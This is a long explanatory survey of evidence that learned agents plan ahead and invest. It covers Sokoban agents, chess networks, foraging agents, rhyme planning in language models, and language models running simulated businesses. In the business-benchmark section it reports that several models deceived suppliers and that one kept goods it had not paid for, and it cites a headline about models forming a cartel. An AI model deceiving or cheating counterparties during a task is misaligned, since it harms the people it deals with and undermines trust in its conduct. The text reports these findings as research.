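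The main objection is that rich heuristics might score just as well. In the workshop with the sign, let $N$ be the number of steps left, $n$ the number of builds needed and $m$ the reward for gathering afterwards. Building is worthwhile if

$$m(N-n) > N.$$

A network could learn to check this inequality and respond correctly to signs it had never seen, without representing any sequence of builds and gathers. Success in new situations therefore shows that the network isn't relying on a memorised table, but doesn't show that it plans ahead, since it could be applying a good formula.

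Nobody knows of a comparably short formula for Sokoban. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, which in practice means that no known method solves every level efficiently as levels grow. But that result applies to levels of unlimited size. On a small board with four boxes, a large collection of rules about corners, walls and blocked corridors might be enough. Guez and colleagues trained a small network whose memory they wiped after every step, so it could not carry a plan from one move to the next. It still solved about 95% of their easier levels, so a high success rate is weak evidence of planning.

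### A puzzle agent that does better after waiting

The main agent of Guez and colleagues, DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), has a memory laid out as a grid that matches the board. Before each move, it runs the same three layers three times, and each run is called a *tick*. It has no explicit model of the game and no built-in search, and it learned by an actor–critic method. The agent received 10 for completing a level, 1 for each box it pushed onto a target and −1 for each box it pushed off, with a small penalty per step, so its reward did not depend only on the outcome. An early push could earn 1 but make it impossible to complete the level and earn the 10.

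Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They asked whether a network's inner workings should disqualify it as a planner if it imitated one almost perfectly. They looked for three signs of planning: success in new situations, efficient learning from limited data and better results with more thinking time.

After a billion steps of training, the DRC agent solved 99% of new levels from the easier set. A competing agent designed to simulate future moves solved 84%, and two others with planning-like structure solved 56% and 57%. When DRC trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, compared with a gap of 33.5 points for a smaller version. When DRC was trained on levels with four boxes and tested on levels with seven, its performance fell by only 3.5%.

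The most informative result comes from giving the agent extra time to think. The experimenters held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, while the board stayed the same. This raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. If the agent had only matched boards to stored responses, seeing the same board again should not have helped, so the network must have been using the extra steps to compute something. An agent with a simpler memory did not improve.

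In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a similar agent and studied how it uses extra thinking time. Six extra thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, but more than 16 brought a slight decline. The agent could solve some levels only with the extra thinking steps. Without them, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early, whereas with them it waited for the push that left the rest of the puzzle solvable.

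The agent also learned to gain extra time to plan by walking in small loops. Early in a level, it sometimes circled back to where it started without touching a box, even though each step carried a penalty of 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues examined 13,702 such loops and found that most began within the first five steps, when a hasty push is most dangerous. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early loops.

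They also retrained the agent with an explicit option to stand still, at a lower penalty than moving. As they lowered the penalty for standing still, the agent did it more, while the total time it spent on loops and waiting stayed about the same. The loops had evidently given the agent time to think. Training had taught it to accept a small penalty now for a better chance of the large reward later, even though nobody had rewarded it for thinking.

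### Reading the plan and changing it

Gains from thinking time show that the agent computes something useful before it acts, but not that the computation involves a plan. Bush and colleagues therefore trained a DRC agent for 250 million steps and tested whether its memory contained, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either value could also be "never".

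To find this information they used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. Each probe had only 160 weights and took as input the memory at a single square, so it could hardly solve the puzzle by itself. Probes given the raw board instead did much worse. When the researchers drew the predictions for all squares as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes had gaps, but together they looked like a plan for the level.

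The plan also changed before the agent moved. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and read out the plan after each tick. On average over 1,000 episodes, the plans became steadily better at predicting what the agent later did. In some levels, the agent first planned a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In others, it reassigned the boxes to different targets.

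A readable plan might still have no effect. A probe can pick up information that is present in a network but never used, in the way a car's dashboard shows the speed without determining it. Bush and colleagues tested for this by changing the plan directly. If $g$ is the memory at a square and $w_k$ the probe's weights for a direction $k$, they replaced it with

$$g' = g + w_k,$$

which makes the memory look more as if the agent intended to go in direction $k$. They designed levels with a short and a long route. On the short route they added the vector for "never", and at the start of the long route they added the vector for the direction leading into it. An intervention counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the longer route, which it would not normally choose. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar size.

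| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors sometimes worked too, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can drive the agent off it. Their success rates varied widely between sets, with a standard deviation of more than 30 points for the agent's route, so the comparison is rough. But the probe vectors did far better in most cases, and the plan read out after an intervention usually showed the new route, so the agent seems to have followed the altered plan rather than malfunctioned.

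These levels were small and hand-made. Taufeeque and colleagues tried a more precise intervention on difficult standard levels. Altering the predicted direction of a box changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. The agent often resisted changes that would have trapped a box. The figure rose to 82.5% when the researchers counted an intervention as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked. When they stopped intervening, the agent usually worked out a better plan and followed it. Their probe could predict more than 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

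Bush and colleagues also checked when the plans appeared during training by saving a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million. The copies whose plans were easier to read also gained more from extra thinking time. This makes it likely that the plans improve during that extra time.

### How the search works

The agent appears to have learned a form of *bidirectional search*. It extends possible routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. If each end grows by one square per round, a 12-square route takes six rounds instead of 12. The network does this for several boxes at once, because it performs the same computation on every square of the grid. Programs like MuZero, by contrast, simulate moves forwards from the current position.

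*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces much of this mechanism in the network's weights. The memory consists of many grids of numbers, or *channels*. In a "right" channel, a high number on a square means that the agent will push a box there to the right. Certain weights copy this number to the next square on the right, where the box would be after the push. Training thus produced part of a model of the game, although the agent is model-free in the programmers' sense.

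Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which the same weights pass back along a route. This weakens the route from the blocked end and lets an alternative grow. Where two routes leave a square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains active. When the researchers removed the weights that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

To check that these channels hold the plan, the researchers erased what 59 of them had stored from earlier steps. This reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. They also found the key mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starting points. After they strengthened the weights that extend routes, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level, though it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

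Evaluation is the condition most open to argument. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. They found no sign of such values. The later work found that routes do compete, but not on calculated return. Each step reduces the agent's reward, yet the channels don't represent a route's length. Short routes usually win because they connect first, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

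The network predicts whether a push leads towards a target or into a wall, and it discards routes that fail. This meets Bush and colleagues' definition of planning, which requires evaluation by predicted consequences but does not require the agent to calculate reward. Someone who reserves "planning" for a comparison of expected returns could reasonably call this a good route-finding procedure instead.

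It is also unclear how far the finding extends. DRC's memory has the same shape as the board, and it repeats its computation before every move, which suits route-finding well. Guez and colleagues found that a recurrent network without the grid structure solved only 74% of the easier levels. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a different type of network, but say it remains open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

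### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that normally combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network without the search. The network proposes a move after processing the board once, yet it plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

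The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not. The best line in each puzzle is at least three moves long: the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. They ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied the activity for one square from the altered run into the original run. If the network had been using information stored on that square, its choice of move should change.

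The network relied unusually heavily on the square where the player's second move would land. Interfering with that square in one of the middle layers lowered the odds of the correct first move enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. The network therefore needed some information about the second move to find the first. A probe could also identify the second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network.

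Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Cutting the connection between these two squares did more damage than cutting all 4,095 of the component's other connections between squares at once.

These experiments show that the network represents and uses a future move, but not that it compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers several sequences of moves and processes positions up to seven moves ahead. How much it looked ahead varied greatly with the position. Jenner and colleagues had chosen hard tactical puzzles, and in quieter positions the network may rely on simpler patterns.

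Leela's developers trained its network to predict the output of tree searches by an earlier version, so it received a target for every position and did not learn directly from delayed reward. The network still developed look-ahead, which supports the point that the need to find good moves on unfamiliar boards matters more than the timing of the reward. But because a search algorithm produced those targets, the network is weaker evidence than the Sokoban agent for what reinforcement learning will discover.

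A network may find the winning move by looking ahead and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out Leela's top move after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, a middle layer's top move was the winning one, but the final output was a different move. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The tests of Jenner and colleagues gave similar results on these puzzles. The winning line was represented and still influenced the output, so the look-ahead itself had not failed.

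The network's last layers had replaced the winning move with a safer one. Most of the winning lines began with or included a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's activity away from its preference for safety, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Its plan was one of several influences on the move it played, including a habit of playing safe, so planning is a matter of degree.

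### Foraging with a memory of the landscape

Unlike in Sokoban and chess, where the whole board is visible, an agent in *ForageWorld* sees only a small area around itself. It must find food and water while avoiding predators in a simulated landscape of 96 × 96 squares. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained model-free agents in this environment with PPO and a recurrent memory. The agents received reward for keeping their health, food, water and energy above half the maximum.

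In a new landscape the agents first explored in widening loops and later returned by direct routes to places where they had found food. They preferred places where they had seen more prey and met fewer predators. The researchers could use an agent's memory to predict its position 50 to 100 steps later better than chance. They interpret this as evidence that the agents plan that far ahead.

The evidence is weaker than for the Sokoban agent. An agent's position can be predictable without a plan, for example if it habitually returns to its starting point, as these agents often did. The researchers had also trained the agents on an extra task, keeping track of their position relative to the start. Without this task, predictions from the agents' memory were no better than chance, and the agents did worse in large landscapes. So the survival reward alone did not produce the representation that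 the claim depends on. An experimenter could change the location of a food patch in an agent's memory and see whether the agent walks to the new place. A positive result would show that the agent uses a stored destination, but not that it compares destinations by the rewards they will bring.

### Planning ahead for a word

A language model writes one token at a time, but some words make sense only given later ones. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it", the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The researchers found a representation of "rabbit" that was active before the model wrote the word. When they changed this representation, the final word and the words leading up to it changed.

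*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) proposes a two-part test for planning. The model's representation of a later word must cause it to write that word, and must also cause it to write an earlier context in which the word fits. Being able to predict the word from the model's activity isn't enough. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, its next numbers are easy to predict, but it doesn't need a plan to write them. A model that writes "The capital of Texas is Austin" may represent "Austin" before it writes "is", but it would have written "is" anyway.

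Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to represent the noun in advance to choose correctly between "a" and "an". The smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" where it was correct. When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the features representing the coming noun, models that had chosen "an" correctly became less likely to do so. Boosting the same features helped models that had chosen wrongly.

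This is planning one word ahead. On couplets, the larger models rhymed more than half the time, but Hanna and Ameisen found little evidence that the rhyme word shaped the rest of the line. *What's the plan?* (2026) reaches a more positive conclusion for 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Shifting a model's activity towards a different rhyme also changed the words before the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen also saw more planning when they pushed their models towards a chosen word. One explanation is that many models can adapt a sentence to a word that experimenters impose, but less often select one far in advance themselves.

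Another possible source of disagreement is that a model can hold information it doesn't use. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places in a network where a probe can read the coming rhyme from places where replacing the activity leads the model to a different rhyme. Only a change in the rhyme shows that the model relies on the information there.

The rhyme experiments only partly meet the three conditions for planning set by Bush and colleagues. They show that a goal influences the steps towards it, but a single future word is not a sequence of actions, and a model could choose words that lead to "rabbit" without comparing it with other endings. We also learn little about delayed reward from these abilities, since language models learn most of what they know about sentences by predicting text.

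### Is written reasoning planning?

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they act. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained largely by reinforcement learning, revises its approach partway through its written reasoning, and Bush and colleagues compare this to their Sokoban agent's behavior. Such text can contain everything the definition requires. In the workshop with the sign, a model might write that eight builds and four gathers earn 16 while gathering throughout earns 12, so it will build.

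*The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) compares models that name each action directly with models that first write down how each action would change the situation. The second format allows a *depth-first search*, in which the model follows one sequence of actions until it fails, then returns to an earlier point and tries another. This is decision-time planning if the predictions are about the case at hand and the model acts on the result. Here the text serves as working memory, but a search in the network's internal activity would also fit the definition.

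The written reasoning might also have little to do with the action. When the reward depends only on the outcome and the whole attempt gets credit, training reinforces every token in a successful attempt, including reasoning that played no part in the success. A model could choose to build as soon as it reads the sign, then write a calculation that happens to agree. Or it could write the calculation out of habit and act on some other cue.

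*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) offers a way to investigate this. The study has a language-model agent find its way through a grid, and trains a decoder to read the agent's route from its internal activity before and after it writes its reasoning. The decoder has to give all the steps at once, because otherwise it could use its first few guesses to work out the rest, and would be doing the planning itself. If the full route is readable before the agent writes, that would suggest that the model planned internally and mostly used the text to report the result, whereas a route readable only afterwards would suggest that the model worked it out by writing.

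As in Sokoban, the most direct test is to change the plan. An experimenter could let the model write its calculation for the workshop, then alter the text so that gathering after eight builds yields 2 instead of 4. Building would now seem to yield 8, less than the 12 from gathering throughout. If the model switches to gathering, the written comparison guides its choice. If it still builds, its choice may not depend on the written calculation, or it may have reread the sign and noticed the error. To tell these apart, the experimenter would have to alter the sign too, or stop the model from rereading it.

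## Investment: giving up reward now for more later

An agent that builds first gives up early reward, whether it plans ahead or follows a habit. In the workshop, it first falls behind an agent that only gathers, then overtakes it on the eighth step. Most people would call this investing, but they also use the word for behaviour unrelated to any later gain.

### Three conditions

An agent invests if three conditions hold:

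1. *Cost.* For a while, the agent earns less reward than it could have earned by acting differently.
2. *Gain.* Its actions later bring in more than they cost. The agent ends up with more than if it had taken the near-term reward, and more than if it had stood idle in the meantime.
3. *Dependence.* If an experimenter removes the later gain and the agent has a chance to notice, the agent stops.

Anyone who knows the rules of the task can calculate the reward given up and the later gain. Both have to be calculated for a whole plan rather than for one action, since a single build followed by 19 gathers just loses a point. Dependence is a fact about the agent, so testing for it takes an experiment. In the workshop, the experimenter could change the rules so that gathering still gives a reward of 1 after five builds, and post the change on the sign at the entrance.

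Exploration also gives up reward, but in return for information. Suppose the workshop has a lever that might or might not give reward, and an agent pulls it to find out. Once the agent knows the answer, it no longer has that reason to pull the lever, but it would still have a reason to build even if it knew everything about the workshop.

Waiting is harder to distinguish from investment, because it also gives up reward now for more later. A fruit might be worth 1 now and 3 when ripe. An agent that leaves it on the tree does nothing to make it ripen, so the agent can be patient without having learned how to raise its later reward. In the workshop, waiting alone doesn't increase reward. Five idle steps and 15 gathers earn 15, while five builds and 15 gathers earn 45.

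Finally, the act itself may bring reward. If an agent receives a bonus of 4 per build, building is worthwhile even without a later gain.

| Behaviour | Example | Change that should end it |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Building so that gathering pays 3 | Five builds no longer raise the reward for gathering |
| Exploration | Pulling a lever to see what it does | The agent already knows what it does |
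| Waiting | Leaving a fruit to ripen | The fruit no longer ripens |
| Rewarded act | Building for a bonus | The bonus disappears |

### Hard cases

Some agents for the game *Minecraft* receive a reward the first time they make each tool. Making a stone pickaxe prepares the agent to mine iron, but it also earns an immediate reward. If an experimenter made iron impossible to mine and the agent still made the pickaxe, this would show only that the agent collects the reward for the pickaxe.

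A chess program that receives reward only for winning loses no reward when it gives up its queen to force checkmate. The sacrifice seems like an investment because the program gives up material, which people use to estimate who is ahead. It would meet the cost condition only if the program also received reward for the pieces it held.

The Sokoban agents that walked in small loops accepted a penalty in exchange for time to think. They made far fewer early loops when the experimenters gave them that time, so the looping depended on the time it gained them. But an agent walking in a loop was waiting for its own computation and changed nothing on the board.

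An agent might also keep building after the experimenter has made the machine useless. It may not have detected the change, it may be repeating a habit that was rewarded for thousands of episodes, or it may have come to value building for its own sake. The agent is no longer investing in any of these cases, although the same five builds were an investment under the old rules.

### Small rewards as competition

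Sparse reward can make investment easier by removing the immediate rewards that compete with it. When the workshop gives rewards promptly, the agent gives up 5 in reward by building five times. In the version that gives a single reward at closing time for one exact sequence, gathering early brings no reward, so the agent has no small reward to turn down. The tasks built for Temporal Value Transport also offered no reward in the first phase, so the agent gave up nothing by preparing then.

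The learner still has to find the distant reward, which is the usual difficulty with sparse rewards. Preparation that gives up no immediate reward also does not count as investment in this sense. An agent trained this way has never had to refuse an immediate reward, so we would have to test whether it would.

The sliding-tile game *2048* has the opposite structure. The player pushes all the tiles on a 4 × 4 grid in one direction, and two equal tiles that meet merge into one of double the value. Each merge scores the value of the new tile, so points arrive constantly. A high total requires large tiles, which a player can build only by keeping the board orderly, usually with the largest tile in a corner. Merging two 64s now earns 128 points, but the move may push the largest tile out of place. Saligram, Bhathal and Manihani (2025) argue that these frequent points lead learners to play greedily,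 which soon fills the board.

They compared four algorithms. DQN and PPO were the standard ones. QR-DQN estimates the spread of possible returns as well as their average. Their own H-DQN adds a memory and sums several rewards before it relies on an estimate. Each trained for 5,000 games, and H-DQN also had a longer run. Every agent then played 1,000 test games:

| Algorithm | Training games | Average score | Best score | Games reaching a 1024 tile or higher |
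|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 5,000 | 1,443 | 3,988 | 0% |
| PPO | 5,000 | 1,831 | 5,756 | 0% |
| QR-DQN | 5,000 | 3,479 | 8,660 | 15% |
| H-DQN | 5,000 | 5,694 | 18,210 | 32% |
| H-DQN | 9,000 | 6,536 | 41,828 | 59% |

DQN moved in each direction about a quarter of the time. After 5,000 games, H-DQN moved right or up 88% of the time, which keeps the large tiles in one corner. Nobody programmed it to do this, but all the agents received a tiny bonus for orderly rows and columns. Saligram and colleagues nevertheless claim to have used no reward shaping.

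The scores are safer to use for ranking than as exact measurements, because they are inconsistent with the reported tiles. Under the game's usual scoring, a game that produces a 2048 tile scores at least 18,432 points. The shorter H-DQN run made one in 89 test games, but its best reported score is 18,210.

The comparison also changes the algorithm but not the points, so it cannot show that the points cause the poor play. To test that, an experimenter would have to train the same algorithm twice, once with points for every merge and once with reward only for the largest tile at the end. Over a whole game, the points favour good play because most of them come from making large tiles. But they mislead a learner that gives too much weight to the next few moves or fails to connect an orderly board with the merges it later makes possible. Removing the points could make play worse, since a beginner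 would then have almost nothing to learn from.

### Leaving a patch that still pays

Foraging offers a more exact test, because biologists know the best policy. As an animal eats the berries in a patch, it finds the remaining ones more slowly. At some point it should walk to a fresh patch, even though it finds no food on the way. According to Eric Charnov's *marginal value theorem* (1976), it should leave when its rate of finding berries falls to the average rate for the whole environment, including travel time.

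In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) built a simulated world with two patches. The reward in a patch fell by about 1% for every step the agent spent there, and entering one patch restored the other. The agents could see from a patch's colour how depleted it was. The researchers trained 12 agents with a model-free actor–critic method, three at each of four discount factors, and varied the distance between the patches from episode to episode.

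The agents left a patch after 122 steps on average, when it still gave about 30% of its initial reward, and then travelled for about 58 steps without reward. As the theorem predicts, they delayed this investment when it required more travel, staying roughly ten steps longer for each extra metre between the patches.

The agents still left too late, by an average of 15.8 steps. Discounting should cause this delay, because the berries in the old patch come now and those in the new one come only after the walk. Agents with a discount factor closer to 1 left closer to the time given by the theorem. The researchers then recalculated the best leaving time for each agent's own discount factor, and the average error shrank to 0.9 steps. With a standard error of 2.8, that is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but also compatible with a true average error of six or seven steps. Some agents left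 slightly early at some distances and slightly late at others.

This is good evidence that the agents give up reward now and gain more later, but only partial evidence that their choice to leave depends on the later gain. Changing the distance between patches changes how much reward the agents give up by leaving, but the later gain is always available. A direct test would stop the other patch from recovering and see whether the agents stay where they are. The agents also had plenty of practice at all these distances, so they could have learned when to leave without predicting anything. Wispinski and colleagues found activity in one agent's memory that rose during each visit to a patch. It rose faster before early departures and covered a wider range when the patches were farther apart. This activity resembles a running total that triggers departure at a threshold, which would be enough to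 invest well in this environment without planning.

### Economies in strategy games

In *StarCraft II*, players gather minerals and spend them on workers, buildings and soldiers. A worker gathers more minerals but does not fight, so a player who trains workers early is weaker for a while and stronger later.

DeepMind and the game's developer, Blizzard, released a small practice task in 2017 that isolates this kind of spending. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each marine it trains. Marines require barracks and supply depots, and extra workers speed everything up, but none of these earns a reward. The best agent in the original study trained about six marines per episode on average, compared with 138 for a human tester. A year later, Vinicius Zambaldi and colleagues reported 123 for an agent with a different kind of network and far more experience. Since only marines earned rewards, the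 agent must have learned to spend on buildings from the reward that came later.

DeepMind's AlphaStar, trained on the full game of StarCraft II, outranked 99.8% of human players in 2019. Its main reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, without discounting. During training, DeepMind saw early rushes give way to slower strategies, some of which used more workers than human players usually do. This looks like learned investment, but AlphaStar had already learned to run an economy by imitating human games, and it received extra reward for following human build orders. The outcome reward could then adjust how much it spent on the economy.

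OpenAI Five's economy in Dota 2 is weaker evidence, because collecting resources brought reward directly. A strategy that OpenAI described in 2018 is a better candidate. The agent repeatedly gave up its own safe lane, the part of the map where its heroes could earn gold with the least risk, to take control of its opponents' safe lane. But OpenAI subtracted the opposing team's average reward from that of the agent's team, so depriving opponents of gold also raised the agent's reward immediately. The agent might therefore have given up less immediate reward than it seems, or none.

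### Diamonds in Minecraft

Finding a diamond in *Minecraft* takes many steps of preparation. The player cuts wood, makes a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, makes a stone pickaxe to mine iron, smelts the iron in a furnace and finally makes an iron pickaxe. Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported in 2023 that their program DreamerV3 could do this without human demonstrations. It learns a model of the game and trains its policy on sequences that the model predicts.

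DreamerV3 received a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones, from the first log to the diamond, so it was rewarded for most of its preparation along the way. Each milestone earned a reward only once per episode. The first piece of cobblestone brought a reward, but a furnace takes eight, and the other seven brought none until the furnace was finished. Collecting those seven was a small investment at most, since the agent usually had no other reward within reach at the time.

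Dreamer 4, from 2025, got its help from recordings of people playing. Hafner and colleagues trained it on about 2,500 hours of these recordings, from which it learned to predict the game's images and to imitate the players. It then practised inside its own predictions. Although it never played the real game during training, it found a diamond in 0.7% of hour-long test games, and it did better with this practice than with imitation alone. But the people in the recordings had already worked out which tools to make first, and the program trained on intermediate tasks as well as on diamonds. Neither program discovered the whole chain of investments from only a reward at its end.

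### Language models running businesses

Since 2025, researchers have tested language models as managers of simulated companies, where money spent on stock or advertising returns only later. Most of these tests use finished models, so a failure shows how a model handles delayed consequences, but not what it would learn if its training rewarded the final profit.

The first well-known test, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), had models run a vending machine. The best models made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some runs, for example because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. These failures did not coincide with the model's working memory filling up.

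Its successor gives each model $500 and a simulated year, and scores it by the money it has at the end. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. By September, GPT-6 Astra led the table with $15,515, according to *Vending-Bench 2* from Andon Labs, the company that runs the test. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page quotes Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

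A model that bargains well can make a lot of money in a business simulation without investing well, so its final balance is not enough to show how it earned the money. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers, and that GPT-6 Sol, which averaged $14,428, kept goods it had not paid for. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee trade, the leading models stood out by selling at higher prices, and the best one also paid far less for its inputs.

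Some failures do concern investment. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 placed only small orders in the vending test and so never got wholesale prices. GPT-5.1 made the opposite mistake by paying in advance for an order from a supplier that turned out to have gone out of business.

Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-Bench*, made early spending unavoidable. A model runs a software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. Advertising, research and product development cost money at once, and their effects on revenue may take weeks. Only the cash on the last day counts. Each of 16 models had three runs:

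| Manager | Cash after best run | Runs ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | $15.8 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $0.07 million | 1 of 3 |

The other 11 models did no better than Qwen 3.7 Max, and four of them went bankrupt in every run. In the successful runs, the models spent early. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol quickly built large customer bases and later let them shrink, while Claude Fable 5 kept a smaller one almost to the end. Claude Opus 4.7 soon switched to cutting spending and protecting its cash, and finished with 7% of what it started with. But early spending did not guarantee success, since GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs were bankrupt by about day 190. GPT-5.5 reached $6.6 million partway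 through a run and ended it with $33,000.

The rule-based program is harder to beat than it sounds, because Chen and colleagues tried many versions of its rules and kept the best. It fixed its prices, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted capacity to recent use, all without a language model.

Near the end of the simulation, investments no longer have time to pay off, so a manager who spends for later gain should cut back. Claude Fable 5 planned to do so. On day 469, it wrote a program to forecast its cash, in which weekly spending on operations falls from $35,000 to $7,000 over the final weeks. Its customer base was also shrinking, which might explain part of the cut. When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days, every model they tested finished with less than it started with. The models may have begun projects too slow to pay off in 50 days, or they may have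 just run the company badly.

Survival was also a problem in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), which had eleven models manage a firm's finances. Only 16% of runs lasted the full 132 simulated months, and larger models did not reliably do better.

### Noticing a loss and acting on it

The most detailed evidence comes from *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026), in which models buy fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over 90 days. Each morning the model starts afresh, with access to the business records and its own notes. Buying too little saves money that day, but empty shelves lose sales that never appear in the records. In some versions, restaurants that receive incomplete deliveries also order less in the following weeks. The model can prevent this by having local suppliers cover any shortfall, at about two and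 a half times the wholesale price.

Sixteen models completed 859 runs. A fixed rule that ordered enough to cover expected demand plus an extra day and a half made an average profit of $6,412. Only three models beat it: Claude Fable 5.2 made $7,275, Gemini 4 Carbon $7,703 and GPT-6 Astra $7,749. A program written to follow the practice of experienced wholesalers made $10,795.

Bansal and colleagues examined nine of the models more closely and found that all nine bought 5% to 42% less than the fixed rule. Runs with smaller purchases generally made less money. That alone does not show that buying more would have helped, since a business that has lost its customers also needs less stock. But in 107 of the 136 cases where a model had written down its own demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. The researchers also replayed 50 episodes in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had noted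 that it should restock. Placing the orders from the notes raised the quarter's result by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

The models were even slower to protect their customers. In 69 of the 323 runs where incomplete deliveries drove customers away, the model wrote that falling orders were connected to its own shortfalls. It protected all its customers within three days of writing this in only 12 of those 69 runs. Grok 4.7 made the connection in 26 runs but never acted within three days.

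The experiment also tests whether models protect customers for the sake of later gains. Each business has a normal version, identical on the first day, in which incomplete deliveries do not reduce later orders. Protecting customers costs the same in this version but does not bring the main later gain. A model that invests in its customers should therefore increase protection more in the version where they leave. Between day 14 and the end, the difference in this increase averaged 1.5 percentage points across the nine models and was not clearly above zero for any of them. Claude Fable 5.1 increased protection more in the normal version. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon already protected nearly all customers by day 14, so they had little room to increase it. They may have learned the danger earlier, or they may protect customers out of habit.

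In one Gemini 4 Argon run, the model did respond to the evidence. It protected two customers on day 2, found by day 10 that orders from the other four had roughly halved, and protected those four the same morning.

The models' difficulty may come from misjudging delayed effects rather than from a simple dislike of spending. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), language models managing a supply chain gave too little weight to goods they had ordered but not yet received, as people do. A manager who overlooks goods in transit tends to order too much, which is the opposite of buying too little but also involves misjudging an effect that has not arrived yet.

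Bansal and colleagues also trained Qwen3.8-27B on delayed profit. They restored an earlier run to its state on a morning between day 60 and day 85 and had the model finish the quarter four times. Each continuation received a reward of 1 if it made more than the original run and 0 otherwise. After only four updates, they tested the model on a business it had not seen. It reversed its decisions to protect customers 1.0 times per quarter, compared with 5.8 before training. The average loss fell from $5,984 to $4,495, but the $1,489 improvement has a standard error of $1,133, so it could be due to chance.

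The trained model never withdrew protection in the normal version either, where protection mostly wasted money. Its instructions told it to protect every customer from the first day, so training seems to have made it better at following a policy rather than at judging when the policy is profitable. It also spent $11,868 per quarter on expensive local goods, nearly 90% of it when it could have bought from wholesalers on credit. It had not learned to buy the stock that would have made protection cheap.

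### When gains multiply

Rewards in the workshop add up, but many investments multiply what the investor already has. The best choice then depends on whether the investor cares about average or typical wealth.

Suppose a coin toss raises an investor's wealth by 50% or lowers it by 40%. The average result is a gain, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But one win and one loss leave 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original wealth, so a typical investor loses about 5% per round. Starting with 1 and betting everything each time:

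| Rounds | Average wealth | Median wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 2.65 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 131.5 | 0.005 |

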